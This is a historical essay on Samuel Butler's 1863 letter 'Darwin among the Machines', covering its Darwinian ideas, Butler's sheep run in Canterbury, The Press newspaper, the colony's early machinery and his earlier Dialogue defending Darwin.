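# Samuel Butler's 1863 Letter "Darwin among the Machines" and Its New Zealand Setting

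## The letter, its author and the ideas it uses

On Saturday 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a threepenny daily newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter to the editor titled "Darwin among the Machines". Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old sheep farmer, wrote it under the pseudonym "Cellarius". He later became well known for his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Butler took his title and most of his vocabulary from the English naturalist Charles Darwin, whose *On the Origin of Species* was published in November 1859. Butler makes three claims in the letter. First, he says that machines develop as plants and animals do, from a few simple ancestral forms into many complicated ones, and now form a new kingdom of nature. Second, he argues that the people who keep improving machines are making their own successors, and will one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Third,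 he concludes that humanity should go to war with the machines at once and destroy them all.

Nobody seriously disputes that Butler wrote the letter, which is signed *Cellarius*. The word is Latin for the servant in charge of a storeroom or cellar, which is what a butler was, and a later letter to the same newspaper, *Butler and Mesopotamia*, explains the signature as a Latinised form of his name. In a 1901 preface, Butler listed the letter among the origins of *Erewhon*. Henry Festing Jones, his friend and later his biographer, also attributed it to him in a chronology drawn up while looking for Butler's other newspaper work (Jones, 1912). The text is easiest to find in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection edited by Butler's literary executor, R. A. Streatfeild.

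### Butler before New Zealand

Butler came from a family of clergymen, who all expected him to become one too. He was born in December 1835 at the rectory of Langar, in Nottinghamshire. His father, Thomas Butler, was the rector there, and his grandfather had been headmaster of Shrewsbury School and ended his career as a bishop. Butler went to Shrewsbury and then to St John's College, Cambridge, where he took a first-class degree in classics in 1858 and came twelfth in his year, according to Robinson's entry *Butler, Samuel* (1990) in the *Dictionary of New Zealand Biography*. He later told Darwin how much he had enjoyed the *Origin*, and added that he knew nothing of natural history.

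After Cambridge he moved to London to prepare for ordination and worked as a lay reader, an unordained assistant, in the parish of St James's, Piccadilly. There he began to doubt that infant baptism had any effect. The *Dictionary of National Biography*'s *Butler, Samuel* (1912) describes the angry correspondence with his father that followed. The letters did not change his mind, though he depended on his father for all his money.

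Biographers differ on how far the trouble was about religion. The physician Peter Maling, in *An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand*'s *Butler, Samuel* (1966), thought Butler could not take the church's teaching seriously. Robinson sees a broader wish to get away from church, law, education and an overbearing father. Butler himself told Darwin in a letter of October 1865 that he "could not conscientiously take orders" and wanted to study art, but his father disapproved so strongly that he gave up the idea and emigrated. He wrote that six years after the event, but it fits what the biographers report. His account suggests that New Zealand was his second choice, though it may have been his third, since only a month before he sailed he had preferred western Canada.

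Butler first booked passage on the *Burmah*, which vanished at sea with everyone aboard, but he had switched to the *Roman Emperor*. That ship left England on 30 September or 1 October 1859 (Robinson's entry gives both dates) and reached Lyttelton, the port of Christchurch, on 27 January 1860. Streatfeild's preface to *Canterbury Pieces* dates Butler's arrival to October 1859, which must be a confusion with his departure. Butler was therefore at sea when the *Origin* went on sale and can only have read it in the colony, as he told Darwin he had.

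Butler's father had given him roughly £4,000. Butler invested it in sheep, about doubled it, and left for England in June 1864. He settled in London, trained as a painter and exhibited at the Royal Academy. *Erewhon* established his reputation. His several books on evolution, by then hostile to Darwin, added less to it. His autobiographical novel *The Way of All Flesh* came out in 1903, the year after his death.

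### The Canterbury settlement

The colony was nine years old when Butler joined it. The Canterbury Association, which first met in London in 1848, had planned it as a Church of England settlement. The Association's members included two archbishops and five bishops. The main people behind the scheme were John Robert Godley, a devout young Irish squire, and Edward Gibbon Wakefield, a theorist of colonisation whose reputation *Organised Settlement* (2009), in New Zealand's national online encyclopedia Te Ara, describes as "somewhat tarnished". They hoped for 15,000 colonists and, according to Christchurch City Libraries' *John Robert Godley and the founding of Canterbury*, wanted a bishop with a cathedral, 21 clergy and 20 schoolmasters.

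The land belonged to Ngāi Tahu, the main Māori people of the South Island. In June 1848 sixteen of their chiefs signed a deed that sold most of the region to the government but let Ngāi Tahu keep their settlements, food-gathering places and other reserves. When surveyors measured the land later that year, the authorities reduced or ignored many of those reserves. According to Te Ara's *Canterbury region*, Ngāi Tahu never gave up their claim for compensation.

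Wakefield's theory depended on the price of land. The Association asked £3 an acre, a high price for unbroken swamp and tussock, and set aside £1 of it for churches and schools and another £1 for bringing out labourers. The price was also supposed to stop those labourers from buying farms too soon, so that landowners would always have workers to hire. The aim was to reproduce the society of rural England, with gentry at the top and artisans and farm workers underneath. The main body of 780 immigrants landed from four ships in December 1850.

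The historian Robert Peden points out that, under the scheme, the colony was to live by growing grain and other food but had no obvious buyers for it. Wool kept on a long sea voyage, as Peden notes in *The Pastoral Frontier*, and the mills of England and Europe wanted it. Godley saw this early and wrote to his father in 1850 that he would gladly have twenty or thirty unlicensed squatters with 10,000 animals apiece. In 1852 the Association agreed to lease grazing land cheaply, and a rush began for runs, the large tracts of leased Crown land on which colonists grazed their sheep. Graziers had taken up all the plains and low hills by 1855 and had reached the snowfields by 1860. Te Ara's *The Pastoral Industry* (2009) gives the province half a million sheep in 1858 and 16,000 people in 1861, or more than thirty sheep per person.

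The Anglican part of the design lasted better, though nobody tried very hard to keep other denominations out. In the 1861 census, 67 per cent of the province professed the Church of England, compared with 45 per cent of all Europeans in New Zealand. Butler had left home to avoid ordination and settled in a colony that bishops had helped to plan. He still liked what he called its "liberal feeling", but Robinson adds that his irreligious opinions lost him some goodwill there.

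### What the letter borrows from Darwin

Darwin began with facts that any sheep breeder would have accepted. One is variation, the tendency of offspring to differ slightly from their parents and from one another, as puppies in a litter do. Another is inheritance, the passing of such differences from parents to offspring. Darwin mentions families in which several members have albinism or unusually hairy bodies.

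Together, the two allow a breeder to change a flock. Artificial selection is change in a breed because people choose which animals or plants reproduce. One of Darwin's examples was the merino, the breed that supplied Canterbury's wool, the province's main business. He wrote that men in Saxony selected merino sheep as a trade. They set each animal on a table and studied it as a connoisseur studies a picture, three times, months apart, before deciding which sheep were good enough to breed from.

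Darwin's explanation of how nature could do the work of the man at the table starts from numbers. Living things produce far more young than can survive, so they compete for food, space and safety. Darwin called this the struggle for existence. The elephant breeds more slowly than any other known animal, yet in his chapter on the struggle he estimated that one pair, left unchecked, would have fifteen million living descendants after five centuries. Elephants are not nearly that numerous, so most of those possible descendants must die young or never be born. Competition is usually hardest among members of the same species, because they need the same things.

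This leads to natural selection, the survival and reproduction of inherited variations that help their bearers in the struggle. Darwin asks the reader to imagine wolves in a season when food is short and the only plentiful prey is deer. The swiftest and slimmest wolves catch more deer, live longer and leave more cubs, some of which inherit the build. Over many generations the whole population becomes faster and leaner, although nobody has chosen which wolves breed and no wolf has tried to improve the breed. Artificial selection always involves somebody with a purpose, such as producing better wool, and this difference matters when reading Butler's letter.

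Darwin argued that, given enough time, the same process splits one species into several and makes them very different. Common descent is the doctrine that different species come from shared ancestors. His evidence for it included the bones of the human hand, the bat's wing, the porpoise's fin and the horse's leg, which follow one plan despite their different uses. An engineer starting afresh would hardly build a paddle and a wing from the same parts, but a shared ancestor easily explains the similarity. A correspondent had already quoted this example in The Press in March 1863, in a dispute over Butler's first article on Darwin. Darwin was confident that all animals came from at most four or five ancestors, and plants from as few or fewer. He admitted that only analogy would take him one step further, to a single ancestor for all life.

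Common descent also changed what it meant to classify living things. Naturalists had long sorted the world into three kingdoms, mineral, vegetable and animal, and had divided the living ones into smaller and smaller groups, down to genus, species and variety. Darwin held that a good classification of living things is a family tree, which groups creatures by shared ancestry rather than by resemblance. Whales, for example, are shaped like fish but belong with the mammals because of their ancestry.

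A rudimentary organ is a reduced, useless part inherited from an ancestor that had a use for it, and such organs are some of the best clues to ancestry. Whales that are toothless as adults grow teeth before birth, which is hard to explain unless their ancestors used teeth. Darwin compared rudimentary organs to silent letters, which don't help in pronouncing a word but help scholars trace its origin.

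Darwin also gave some weight to use and disuse, the idea that parts of the body grow with use and shrink without it, and that offspring inherit the result. When he weighed duck skeletons, he found that the farmyard duck had lighter wing bones and heavier leg bones, in proportion to the whole skeleton, than the wild duck. He attributed the difference to generations of birds that walked more and flew less. Later biologists rejected this kind of inheritance, but in 1863 it was a respectable part of the theory, and an amateur reading the *Origin* on a sheep run had no reason to leave it out.

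### Self-acting machinery

Butler also takes the term "self-acting" from engineering. Victorians used it for machinery that worked or regulated itself without an attendant, and Butler's letter describes the "self-regulating, self-acting power" that inventors were giving to machines.

The governor of a steam engine is an example of what he meant. It consists of two heavy balls on hinged arms, attached to an upright spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, perhaps because someone has disconnected one of the machines it drives, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and rise. This pulls a linkage that partly closes the steam valve. With less steam the engine slows, the balls sink, and the valve opens again, so the speed stays close to a chosen value. The governor has no awareness of what it is doing, but it does a job that would otherwise need a person to watch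 the engine and adjust the valve.

In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, sent him an essay from the Malay Archipelago titled *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*. In it, Wallace compared natural selection to the governor of a steam engine, which corrects irregularities almost before anyone can notice them. An unbalanced defect cannot become serious in an animal species, he argued, because it makes life harder for its bearers from the first step, and they die out before it can grow. Butler, whose letter does not mention Wallace, made the comparison in the other direction, using animals to explain machines.

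## Sheep, newspaper and machinery in Canterbury, 1860 to 1863

Butler compared machines to animals when he was living among thousands of animals and very few machines. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled writing the letter in the Upper Rangitata district, the mountain country nearly a hundred miles from Christchurch where he kept his sheep. He was writing thirty-eight years later and promised only what he could remember. He also spent much of 1862 and 1863 in town, so he may have written some of the letter there. But he still owned the run in June 1863, and there is no particular reason to doubt his account.

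### Landing and looking for land

Butler's journal confirms that he landed on 27 January 1860. He spent Christmas at sea and first saw New Zealand, at Stewart Island in the far south, on 21 January. The *Roman Emperor* anchored at Lyttelton on the night of Thursday 26 January, but the wind was too strong for boats to put off until one o'clock the next day. The weekdays in the journal fit the calendar for 1860. Jones (1912), in *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue*, a letter asking readers of *The Press* to help him find one of Butler's articles, made much the same mistake as Streatfeild and had Butler arriving at about the time the *Origin* came out. In his full biography, *Samuel Butler, Author of Erewhon (1835-1902)* (1919), Jones gave late January.

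The journal survives in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement* (1863, reprinted in 1914), which Butler's father compiled from his son's journal, letters home and magazine articles. Butler disowned the book. He said that he had not written freely to his family, that they had cut anything freer before printing it, and that he had read only a few pages. He later destroyed the original letters. The editing probably affected his opinions more than figures such as the price of ewes, which his father had no obvious reason to change.

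By 10 February Butler had money from his father and was "fairly puzzled" about how to invest it. One option was to buy sheep and put them out "on terms" with an established runholder, who kept the wool, paid the owner 2s. 6d. a head each year and returned the flock with its increase when the agreement ended. In an example Butler worked out for his family, five hundred young ewes would cost £625. He assumed forty lambs a year for every hundred ewes, half of them female and ready to breed at two years. After seven years he would own 2,582 sheep and have received £1,067 10s. in wool money. Even if the price of a sheep fell from 25s. to 10s., and the 700 oldest animals were worth nothing, he expected to more than double his money.

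He could also buy the lease of an existing run for about £100 per thousand acres. With sheep, buildings, bullocks and two years' expenses, the total came to some £6,000, which he did not have. The cheapest option was to find unclaimed land and apply to the government for it, but there was hardly any left. At the club in Christchurch he heard men argue that the world must be about to end, mainly because there was no more sheep country to find in Canterbury.

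Butler spent the autumn of 1860 riding up river valleys, though he was a poor horseman. In April he and a companion found a small piece of country near Forest Creek, a tributary of the Rangitata. On the same trip he climbed a ridge to look for more grazing and saw Mount Cook instead. The view left him almost breathless, but he then reproached himself for admiring a mountain that was no use for sheep.

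Butler decided to spend the winter on the land before risking a flock there. By June he had put up a "V hut", a thatched roof standing on the ground with no walls. The winter convinced him that the land was too snowy to use on its own, so he bought the lower country next to it. In October he set out from Christchurch with six bullocks pulling a dray, or heavy cart, loaded with a ton and a half of flour, tea, tools, doors, windows and seed potatoes. It snowed for most of three days on the way.

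### How Butler held the run

The leases on all the runs were due to lapse to the government in 1870. Rent began at a farthing an acre and rose to three farthings from the fourth year, when 8,000 acres cost only £25 a year. A runholder risked losing land because anybody could buy freehold inside a run for £2 an acre. He could protect himself by registering a prior right to 250 acres around his homestead and 50 acres around each of his other buildings.

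Butler found out how much this mattered when a man he calls "G—" turned out to have built a hut where Butler wanted his homestead. The survey had put the hut on Butler's side of the boundary, but G— refused compensation and plainly meant to buy the site. Butler set off for the Land Office to buy it first. At dawn the next day he saw G— riding behind him. They travelled together for some miles, and out of politeness neither mentioned the reason for his journey. Butler's horse gave out sixty miles from town, so he borrowed another, forded the Rakaia a few hours before it flooded and reached Christchurch at seven on Thursday morning.

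The Land Office dealt with applicants in the order they had signed its book, and G— had already signed before the office opened. But Butler's solicitor had entered Butler's name on other business the day before, and G—'s name stood directly above it, so G— must have squeezed his in out of turn. The commissioners let Butler buy twenty acres around the hut at the standard price, a total of £40, and a few weeks later he bought G— out.

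Robert Booth, whom Butler hired at £60 a year, recalled in a memoir quoted by Jones that the run covered about 8,000 acres and carried about 3,000 sheep when Butler had held it for about a year. Streams bounded it on two sides and the Rangitata on a third, so Butler named it Mesopotamia, Greek for "between the rivers". These boundaries were valuable to a sheep farmer because they kept other people's animals out. Butler told his father that good boundaries mattered more than good grass, and that his run had both.

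That letter, dated 31 May 1861, was a long and rather legalistic request for another £1,000. Butler forecast that he might have 20,000 sheep within seven or eight years and a net income of £4,000 a year soon after. If Booth's acreage is right, the land could not have carried that many sheep. Butler's own rule for stony ground was one sheep to every acre and a half or two acres, so 20,000 sheep needed at least 30,000 acres. Booth published his memoir half a century later and may have misremembered, but Butler also had a reason to exaggerate, because he was asking his father for money.

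Butler never received the £1,000. Jones thinks he received £4,200 in all, though Butler remembered £4,400, and there was also a loan of £600. By the time he left the colony, this money had grown to £8,000. Jones gives no separate price for the run, so the £8,000 should not be taken as its price. Butler said he could not conceive how he had done it, but he then gave a good explanation. His sheep had bred, wool prices had stayed high, and runs had risen greatly in value since he pieced his together. The 1861 gold rush in Otago, the province to the south, also helped because the miners needed mutton. By August 1862 Butler was reporting ewes at 30s.

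Butler was also deeply in debt to his merchants and saw that a fall in prices could ruin him. In September 1863, three months after the letter appeared, he was in Christchurch arranging to sell. He left his money in the colony at ten per cent interest, which gave him about £800 a year in England.

### Working the flock

Butler knew nothing about sheep when he arrived. On his first evening in Christchurch he listened to talk of sheep, horses, dogs and cattle from seven until midnight, and was startled to hear one gentleman ask another whether he meant to wash this year. The question was about washing sheep before shearing, and Butler concluded that in Canterbury "a person's sheep are himself".

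Butler's advice to newcomers began with the yards, because a farmer could not examine his flock without them. The men drove the sheep into a large yard overnight. At daylight they moved about 600 into a smaller yard, and from there about 100 at a time into a drafting-yard, where the owner could look over each animal. Sheep he wanted to separate went through side gates into pens. The rest left through a gate wide enough for only one or two at a time, and he counted them as they passed. The men had to work quickly, because the hungry ewes would race off to feed once released, and a merino ewe that lost her lamb in the rush might never find it.

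Sheep farmers used the yards for cutting lambs' tails, marking ears, weaning, sending back a neighbour's strays, and culling, which meant picking out the sheep with the worst wool and selling them. This was artificial selection, carried out a hundred animals at a time. Butler used the word "culling" again in the Dialogue, where he describes famine culling wild cats as a farmer culls his flock.

Butler also had to choose rams. Well-bred ones cost £5 to £10 each, and he told his father about a lamb less than six weeks old that had sold for £90. He could afford only £3 rams, which he called good but not good enough. He complained that improving a small flock was much cheaper than improving a large one, so each season with second-class rams would cost him more later. He also wanted to replace the rams at least every two years so that they would not breed with their own offspring.

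Scab, a skin infection caused by mites, could undo all this by spreading from a single animal through a whole flock. The law then required the owner to find securities for £100 and clean the flock within a fixed time or lose the money. Cleaning meant driving every sheep through a dip, a hot bath of tobacco water and sulphur. Butler had no dip of his own in May 1861 and used this as another argument for the £1,000.

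For the rest of the year the farmer planned his day around the sheep. He burnt off old grass in early spring to give them fresh growth. He kept well away from ewes that were lambing, since a frightened young mother might desert her lamb. To teach the flock its boundaries, he waited with his dog at the edge of the run, terrified any sheep that reached it, always at the same place, and left them alone everywhere else. After a month or two they mostly stayed inside. He even had to build his house where it would disturb them least. "These are the real masters of the place", Butler wrote, and he told the new settler that "you exist for them, not they for you". Butler was only partly joking, since he thought that a farmer who made his sheep feed at hours convenient to himself would soon have thin sheep and fewer lambs.

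A good shearer could clip a hundred sheep in a day with hand shears, and bullocks then hauled the wool to port. Powered shearing machines did not reach sheep stations until the late 1880s.

### Eighteen miles from the nearest house

In 1880 Butler wrote that he had first admired Darwin while living eighteen miles from the nearest human habitation and three days' ride from a bookseller. Jones quotes the passage in his 1912 letter. Twenty years earlier Butler had told his family that the V hut was at least twenty-five miles from anyone. Both figures may be right, because the V hut stood about eight miles up Forest Creek and he later moved down to a homestead beside the flats of the Rangitata. Three days was an ordinary traveller's time, but Butler had covered the distance in about a day and a half when he was racing G—.

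The rivers made the distance harder to cover. A flood could close the Rangitata for days, and one cut off an old Irishman at the V hut for ten days with only flour, tea and sugar. By the time Butler got across with some bad beef and a cat in a bag, the Irishman had decided that Butler was drowned and believed he had seen his ghost. Andrew Sinclair, a doctor and botanist, did drown in the river in March 1861, and his companions buried him on Butler's run.

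The station was lonely, but Butler had company. Booth found eight people there, including Butler and himself. They ate together in the kitchen, and afterwards Butler, Booth and the overseer smoked and read in a sitting-room with books, easy chairs and a piano. Butler had brought the piano up by bullock dray, and he played Bach on it. In his letter of 1 October 1865, he told Darwin that he had "worked like a common Servant" on his own run. He did cook, wash up and ford rivers on foot, but he also had comforts that few servants had.

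Butler also had educated company. At another station he met a Cambridge graduate who drove bullocks, examined schoolboys in Christchurch and kept Tennyson's poems under his bed. One Sunday in April 1861, Julius Haast was in the bunk opposite Butler's. Haast, the provincial geologist, was using Mesopotamia as a base for his survey and later founded the museum in Christchurch. English magazines also came up-country, so Butler could follow arguments in England only a few months late, though he may have been three days from a bookshop. He called the magazines "a very staple article of bush diet", and cited the *Saturday Review*, *Cornhill*, *Once a Week* and *Macmillan's* when he defended Darwin in *The Press* in February 1863.

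### *The Press* and its founder

*The Press* began on 25 May 1861. Its founder, James Edward FitzGerald, had been the first editor of the *Lyttelton Times*, the province's oldest newspaper, and then the first Superintendent of Canterbury, the elected head of the provincial government. The usual explanation is that he founded *The Press* to oppose the cost of a railway tunnel from Christchurch to its port. William Sefton Moorhouse, his successor as Superintendent, was determined to build the tunnel, and the *Lyttelton Times* supported him.

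Jones says nothing about FitzGerald's motive. The timing fits the usual account, since workmen started on the tunnel less than two months after the first issue. Butler's letters also show that the debt worried people. Six days after *The Press* first appeared, he wrote to his father predicting that the government would soon need money to pay the interest on "the loan for the railway", and that runholders could then offer double, treble or quadruple rent in return for longer leases. The tunnel promised sheep farmers a better route to market, but it might also lead to much higher rents. It is reasonable to accept opposition to the tunnel as the main reason for the paper, though a former editor and politician could easily have had others.

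Butler knew FitzGerald before *The Press* was founded. Soon after landing he bought his horse, Doctor, for £55 from a man to whom FitzGerald had given him a letter of introduction. Jones calls Butler and FitzGerald intimate friends. He says that Butler often wrote for *The Press* and once ran it for some months while FitzGerald was away, but was never its regular editor. Jones does not date those months, so it is unclear whether Butler was in charge when "Darwin among the Machines" appeared. George Sale, another Cambridge man, edited the paper for its first six months, and Joseph Colborne-Veel succeeded him. Sale later gave Jones his memories of Butler in New Zealand. In early 1863 Butler also got to know the sub-editor, Charles Paine Pauli, whose passage home he later paid.

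The people who printed "Darwin among the Machines" very likely knew who had written it. Some readers could have guessed, because Butler had already used its signature, "Cellarius", in 1861 for three articles called "Our Emigrant" in *The Eagle*, the magazine of his Cambridge college. On 28 October 1863, in a notice preserved on Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, *The Press* announced the arrival of *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement* by "one Samuel Butler" and professed to have "not the remotest conception" who he might be. Butler was in Christchurch at the time and constantly with the sub-editor, so the remark was almost certainly a joke.

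Butler had friends on both sides of the dispute over the tunnel and could hardly have avoided hearing about it. He liked Moorhouse, the politician who was building it, very much and, being young, listened respectfully to everything he said. He also knew Haast, who had come to Canterbury because Moorhouse wanted a geologist to examine the hill that the tunnel was to pass through, and who had tested the rock. Another friend was the journalist who objected to the expense.

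### What machinery there was

There was not much machinery in Canterbury on the day the letter appeared, and nearly all of it was new.

| Machinery | Dates | Position on 13 June 1863 |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal steamers | Calling at Lyttelton from the 1850s | A familiar sight in port |
| Lyttelton tunnel | Work began July 1861; opened December 1867 | Men digging from both ends |
| Telegraph, Lyttelton to Christchurch | Opened 1 July 1862 | In use for nearly a year; the first in New Zealand |
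| Railway, Christchurch to Ferrymead | Opened 1 December 1863 | Under construction |
| *Great Eastern* | Launched January 1858; first Atlantic crossing June 1860 | Never seen in New Zealand |

The tunnel was the largest of the works on land. Jones gives its length as a mile and a quarter, though it is a little over a mile and a half, and he rightly calls it an enormous undertaking for so small a town. The men cut through the rock mostly with hand drills and gunpowder, so the work involved little machinery. The telegraph was more of a novelty. By the middle of 1862 it could carry a message in moments over the hill behind Lyttelton. Butler had climbed that hill in the heat, with his knapsack on a pack-horse, when he first went to Christchurch in January 1860.

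The railway is a more doubtful influence. Moorhouse took Butler for a ride on the first locomotive to run in New Zealand, on its first run between Christchurch and the Heathcote River. Jones gives no date for the ride, but the line did not open to the public until more than five months after the letter, so the ride came too late to influence it unless it was a very early trial. Before the locomotive ran, a colonist could see earthworks and read about engines. In 1860 Butler had described the horse as "your carriage, your coach, and your railway train".

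The *Great Eastern* is the only ship that Butler names in the letter. The English engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry enough coal to reach the East or Australia without refuelling, though it never went into service on the route he had planned. It was 692 feet long, by far the largest ship in the world, and had paddle wheels, a screw propeller and sails. It lay in the Thames during the months Butler spent in London, so he may have seen it there. In September 1859, about three weeks before he sailed for New Zealand, an explosion on board killed several of the crew, which the newspapers covered widely. Butler travelled out under sail and left Lyttelton in 1864 in a sailing barque of only 400 tons.

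Local machinery alone cannot explain the letter. Its opening, which praises the improvements "daily taking place in all sorts of mechanical appliances", would have suited any English newspaper, and Butler then goes back to the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley. He did not need to see the tunnel to write any of this, since he had lived until he was twenty-three in England, a country full of railways and mills.

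Canterbury could still have sharpened the idea, though this is an inference from Butler's circumstances, since he never named a particular machine in the colony as its source. Railways and telegraphs had spread over decades in England, but Butler saw their beginnings in Canterbury within about three years, while most journeys there still depended on horses and bullocks. Machines were new enough there to argue about, and his friends were arguing about one. The province also depended on machinery overseas, because its wool went to English and European mills, and the price it fetched there helped decide whether Butler made a profit.

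James Smithies makes a wider version of the argument in *Return Migration and the Mechanical Age* (2007). He treats Butler as an example of return migration, in which people went out to a colony and later came home, and he thinks histories of colonisation underestimate how many did so. He argues that the movement of people, money and ideas in both directions kept England and New Zealand more or less in step during the middle of the century, even at what looked like the edge of the empire. Butler fits this description well, since his capital came from a Nottinghamshire rectory, his reading came from London, and he went home having doubled his money, which was still invested in Christchurch. The two countries still differed in equipment, and although Butler could read about the *Great Eastern* at Mesopotamia, he had to ride to Christchurch to see a telegraph wire.

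Butler carried one complicated machine around the run, his watch. When he forded the Rangitata in flood, he folded it in a handkerchief and tied it round his neck to keep it dry. During his race against G—, he left it at a station in case he had to swim. In the letter he describes a watch as a beautiful little animal.

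## Butler reads Darwin and defends him in print, 1860 to 1863

By the time *The Press* printed "Darwin among the Machines", Butler had been arguing about Darwin in the same newspaper for nearly six months. He had explained natural selection in a dialogue, defended Darwin in two letters, and written a third letter that the paper had not yet printed. He did not put his name to any of them. These pieces are the best evidence of how well he knew the theory before he applied it to machines.

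### The copy Butler read

Jones reported in his 1912 letter that Butler had recalled in 1880 first seeing the *Origin* in 1860 or 1861. A page reference in Butler's February 1863 defence of Darwin narrows the date. Butler quoted a sentence about a swimming bear and cited pages 201 and 202. The modern editors of his correspondence with Darwin found the passage on page 184 of the first two editions and on page 202 of the third, published in April 1861, so Butler was using the third edition.

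A book published in London that month could hardly have reached Canterbury before July. If this was the first copy Butler read, he read it in the second half of 1861 at the earliest, which still fits the range he remembered. He may have borrowed an older copy before that, since Jones's biography says that copies soon arrived in the colony. But there is no sign of an earlier reading, and people later tended to date these events too early. The Dialogue appeared on 20 December 1862, but Butler dated it to 1861 or 1862, and George Sale, the first editor of *The Press*, dated it to late 1861 or early 1862.

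Numbers and Stenhouse (1999) write in *Darwinism in New Zealand, 1859–1900* that Butler arrived in Lyttelton with the *Origin* in his baggage. This cannot be right, because he was already at sea when the book went on sale.

### How Butler explained natural selection

Butler's *Darwin on the origin of species* (the Dialogue, 1862) is a conversation between F., who admires Darwin, and C., who has struggled through the *Origin* and dislikes it. C. finds Darwin "so hard and logical" and complains that science has no heart. F. replies that a man of science needs no heart while investigating, but can be as warm as he likes in defending what he has found.

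F. then asks what the book is about. C. answers that men come from monkeys, monkeys from something else, and so on back through dogs, horses, pigeons and cheesemites to duckweed. He includes "cirripedes" in the list and asks what a cirripede is. The joke is that cirripedes are barnacles, on which Darwin had written the standard work, but the 1914 reprint obscures it by misprinting the word as "cinipedes". F. says that C.'s account is the usual idea of the book and sounds like nonsense. C. has described a line of descent but given no reason why one animal should have changed into another. F. supplies the reason by getting C. to agree to one statement at a time.

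F. begins by arguing that every species would overrun the world if nothing checked it, and he takes his examples from Canterbury. Cats were breeding fast on the runs, and even sheep, which breed more slowly, could go from 500 ewes to 5,000 "under favourable circumstances". F. does not say how long this takes, but a flock of 500 growing by 25 per cent a year would pass 5,000 after about ten years and four months. That rate is realistic. In the forecast Butler had worked out for his family, 500 ewes became 2,582 sheep in seven years, which is growth of just over 26 per cent a year.

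F. asks C. to imagine this going on for a hundred million years, and wonders where all the animals would stand. Even a century is enough to make his point, since 500 sheep increasing by 25 per cent a year would by then number about two and a half trillion, or nine to every square metre of New Zealand. Something must stop the increase long before that, and the same is true of every other species.

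Quail had been plentiful in Canterbury because they had enough to eat and could hide from hawks in the tussock grass. Then settlers brought cats, and the tussock gave the quail little protection against them. The cats multiplied because they had plenty of food and no natural enemy. F. predicts that within a year or two the cats will have thinned out the larks as well, will have to live on the occasional dead lamb or sheep, and will then starve.

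When cats starve, the weaker, slower and less cunning die first, and F. compares the result with a flock that improves because its owner culls it carefully. This comparison was probably the quickest way for a sheep farmer to understand the theory. Many of Butler's readers picked out their worst sheep in the yards every year and knew how this improved the wool. F. only asks them to see that hunger can have the same effect without anyone choosing which animals die.

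Culling improves a flock only if lambs take after their parents, so F. asks C. to grant variation and inheritance too. F. points out that without them breeders could never have improved sheep and cattle as much as they had.

F. starts with a single simple form of life, or three or four, hundreds of millions of years ago. Changes of food, climate or habit slightly alter some of the descendants. Many of the alterations fail, but those that help their bearers tend to last, and the process begins again from the altered form. With enough time, F. says, the differences could become as large as those between a camel and a pig. Six thousand years, the traditional biblical age of the world, would be far too short, but six hundred million might be enough.

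F. calls competition "the great agent in this development of life" and describes it as a war that is always going on somewhere. A species winning in one place is losing in another, and in time even the winners are "culled and drafted out, some to life and some to death", a phrase taken from the drafting-yard.

Phillips (2014), in *Dialogue on On the origin of species*, calls this an accurate account of the theory for colonists who had not read the book. It is accurate on the main mechanism, but F. makes some things sound more settled than they were. He says geology has formed "a very perfect chain" between the camel and the pig. Butler evidently took the pair from the *Origin*, where Darwin reports that the anatomist Richard Owen had found fossils closing much of the gap between them. Darwin also gave a whole chapter to the gaps in the fossil record, which F. does not mention.

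F.'s last argument is too strong as well. He tells C. that he has no right to reject Darwin's conclusions unless he can show a limit to how far a species can vary. This puts the burden of proof on the wrong person. Breeders had produced very odd pigeons, but nobody had seen pigeons turn into anything else, and C. could fairly have asked for evidence that no limit existed. F. says only that Darwin has treated other objections candidly and that there is no time to go into them. C. goes away unconvinced. He cares very little whether his millionth ancestor was a gorilla, and he declines to read the book again.

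### Christianity in the Dialogue

C.'s most serious objection is that Darwin's theory would destroy Christianity. If it is true, he says, the fall of man never happened, and without a fall there is nothing to redeem. F. answers, "I believe in Christianity, and I believe in Darwin." He argues that since both are true, any conflict between them can only be apparent and temporary. He refuses to alter each a little to make them fit, and would rather admit the difficulty openly and find out exactly what it is.

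This is a promise of reconciliation with no hint of how to achieve it. Butler did not believe it, either. He had told a friend on 14 August 1862, four months before the Dialogue appeared, "For the present I renounce Christianity altogether", in a letter that Jones prints. He had stopped going to church at least a year earlier. The words "for the present" leave some room for a change of mind, and in the same letter Butler called himself open to conviction. But he had just concluded that Jesus did not really die on the cross, and he went on to write a pamphlet arguing this, so he is unlikely to have returned to orthodoxy by December.

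Numbers and Stenhouse take F. for a free thinker who speaks for Butler and C. for a devout, simple-minded Christian. The initials may well stand for those words, though Butler never expands them. But F. professes a faith that Butler had dropped, and C., though he worries about the fall of man, sounds more bored than devout by the end. Butler most likely gave F. this faith out of tact, because he was writing for a largely Anglican public and F. would have persuaded few of them to consider Darwin if he had begun by rejecting the gospel.

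As far as the letters show, Darwin did not cause Butler's loss of faith. In January 1861 Butler told his cousin Philip Worsley that his religious opinions had changed a great deal since he left home. He put this down partly to travel, and also mentioned his careful reading on the voyage out of Edward Gibbon, the sceptical historian of Rome. If Butler first read the *Origin* in its third edition, he had not yet read it when he wrote to Worsley. By August 1861 he thought he might be a Unitarian, a Christian who rejects the Trinity. Jones attributes the final break to Butler's study of the New Testament in Greek.

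### "Barrel-Organs"

On 17 January 1863 *The Press* published an unsigned leading article, "Barrel-Organs", which dealt with Darwin and mentioned the Dialogue in passing. The Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart had noticed how often modern authors revived ancient paradoxes, and had been tempted to think that human invention, like a barrel organ, was limited to a fixed set of tunes. The writer thought that Darwin's theory was also an old one, and had found it in Darwin's grandfather Erasmus Darwin, a physician and poet, in the Scottish judge Lord Monboddo, who had theories about monkeys and tails, and in Giordano Bruno, whom the Inquisition burnt in 1600.

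He traced the idea back further, to Pythagoras, and preferred Pythagoras's version because it let souls go down as well as up. In that version, he wrote, Darwin's slave-making ants would once have been cotton and tobacco growers in Virginia.

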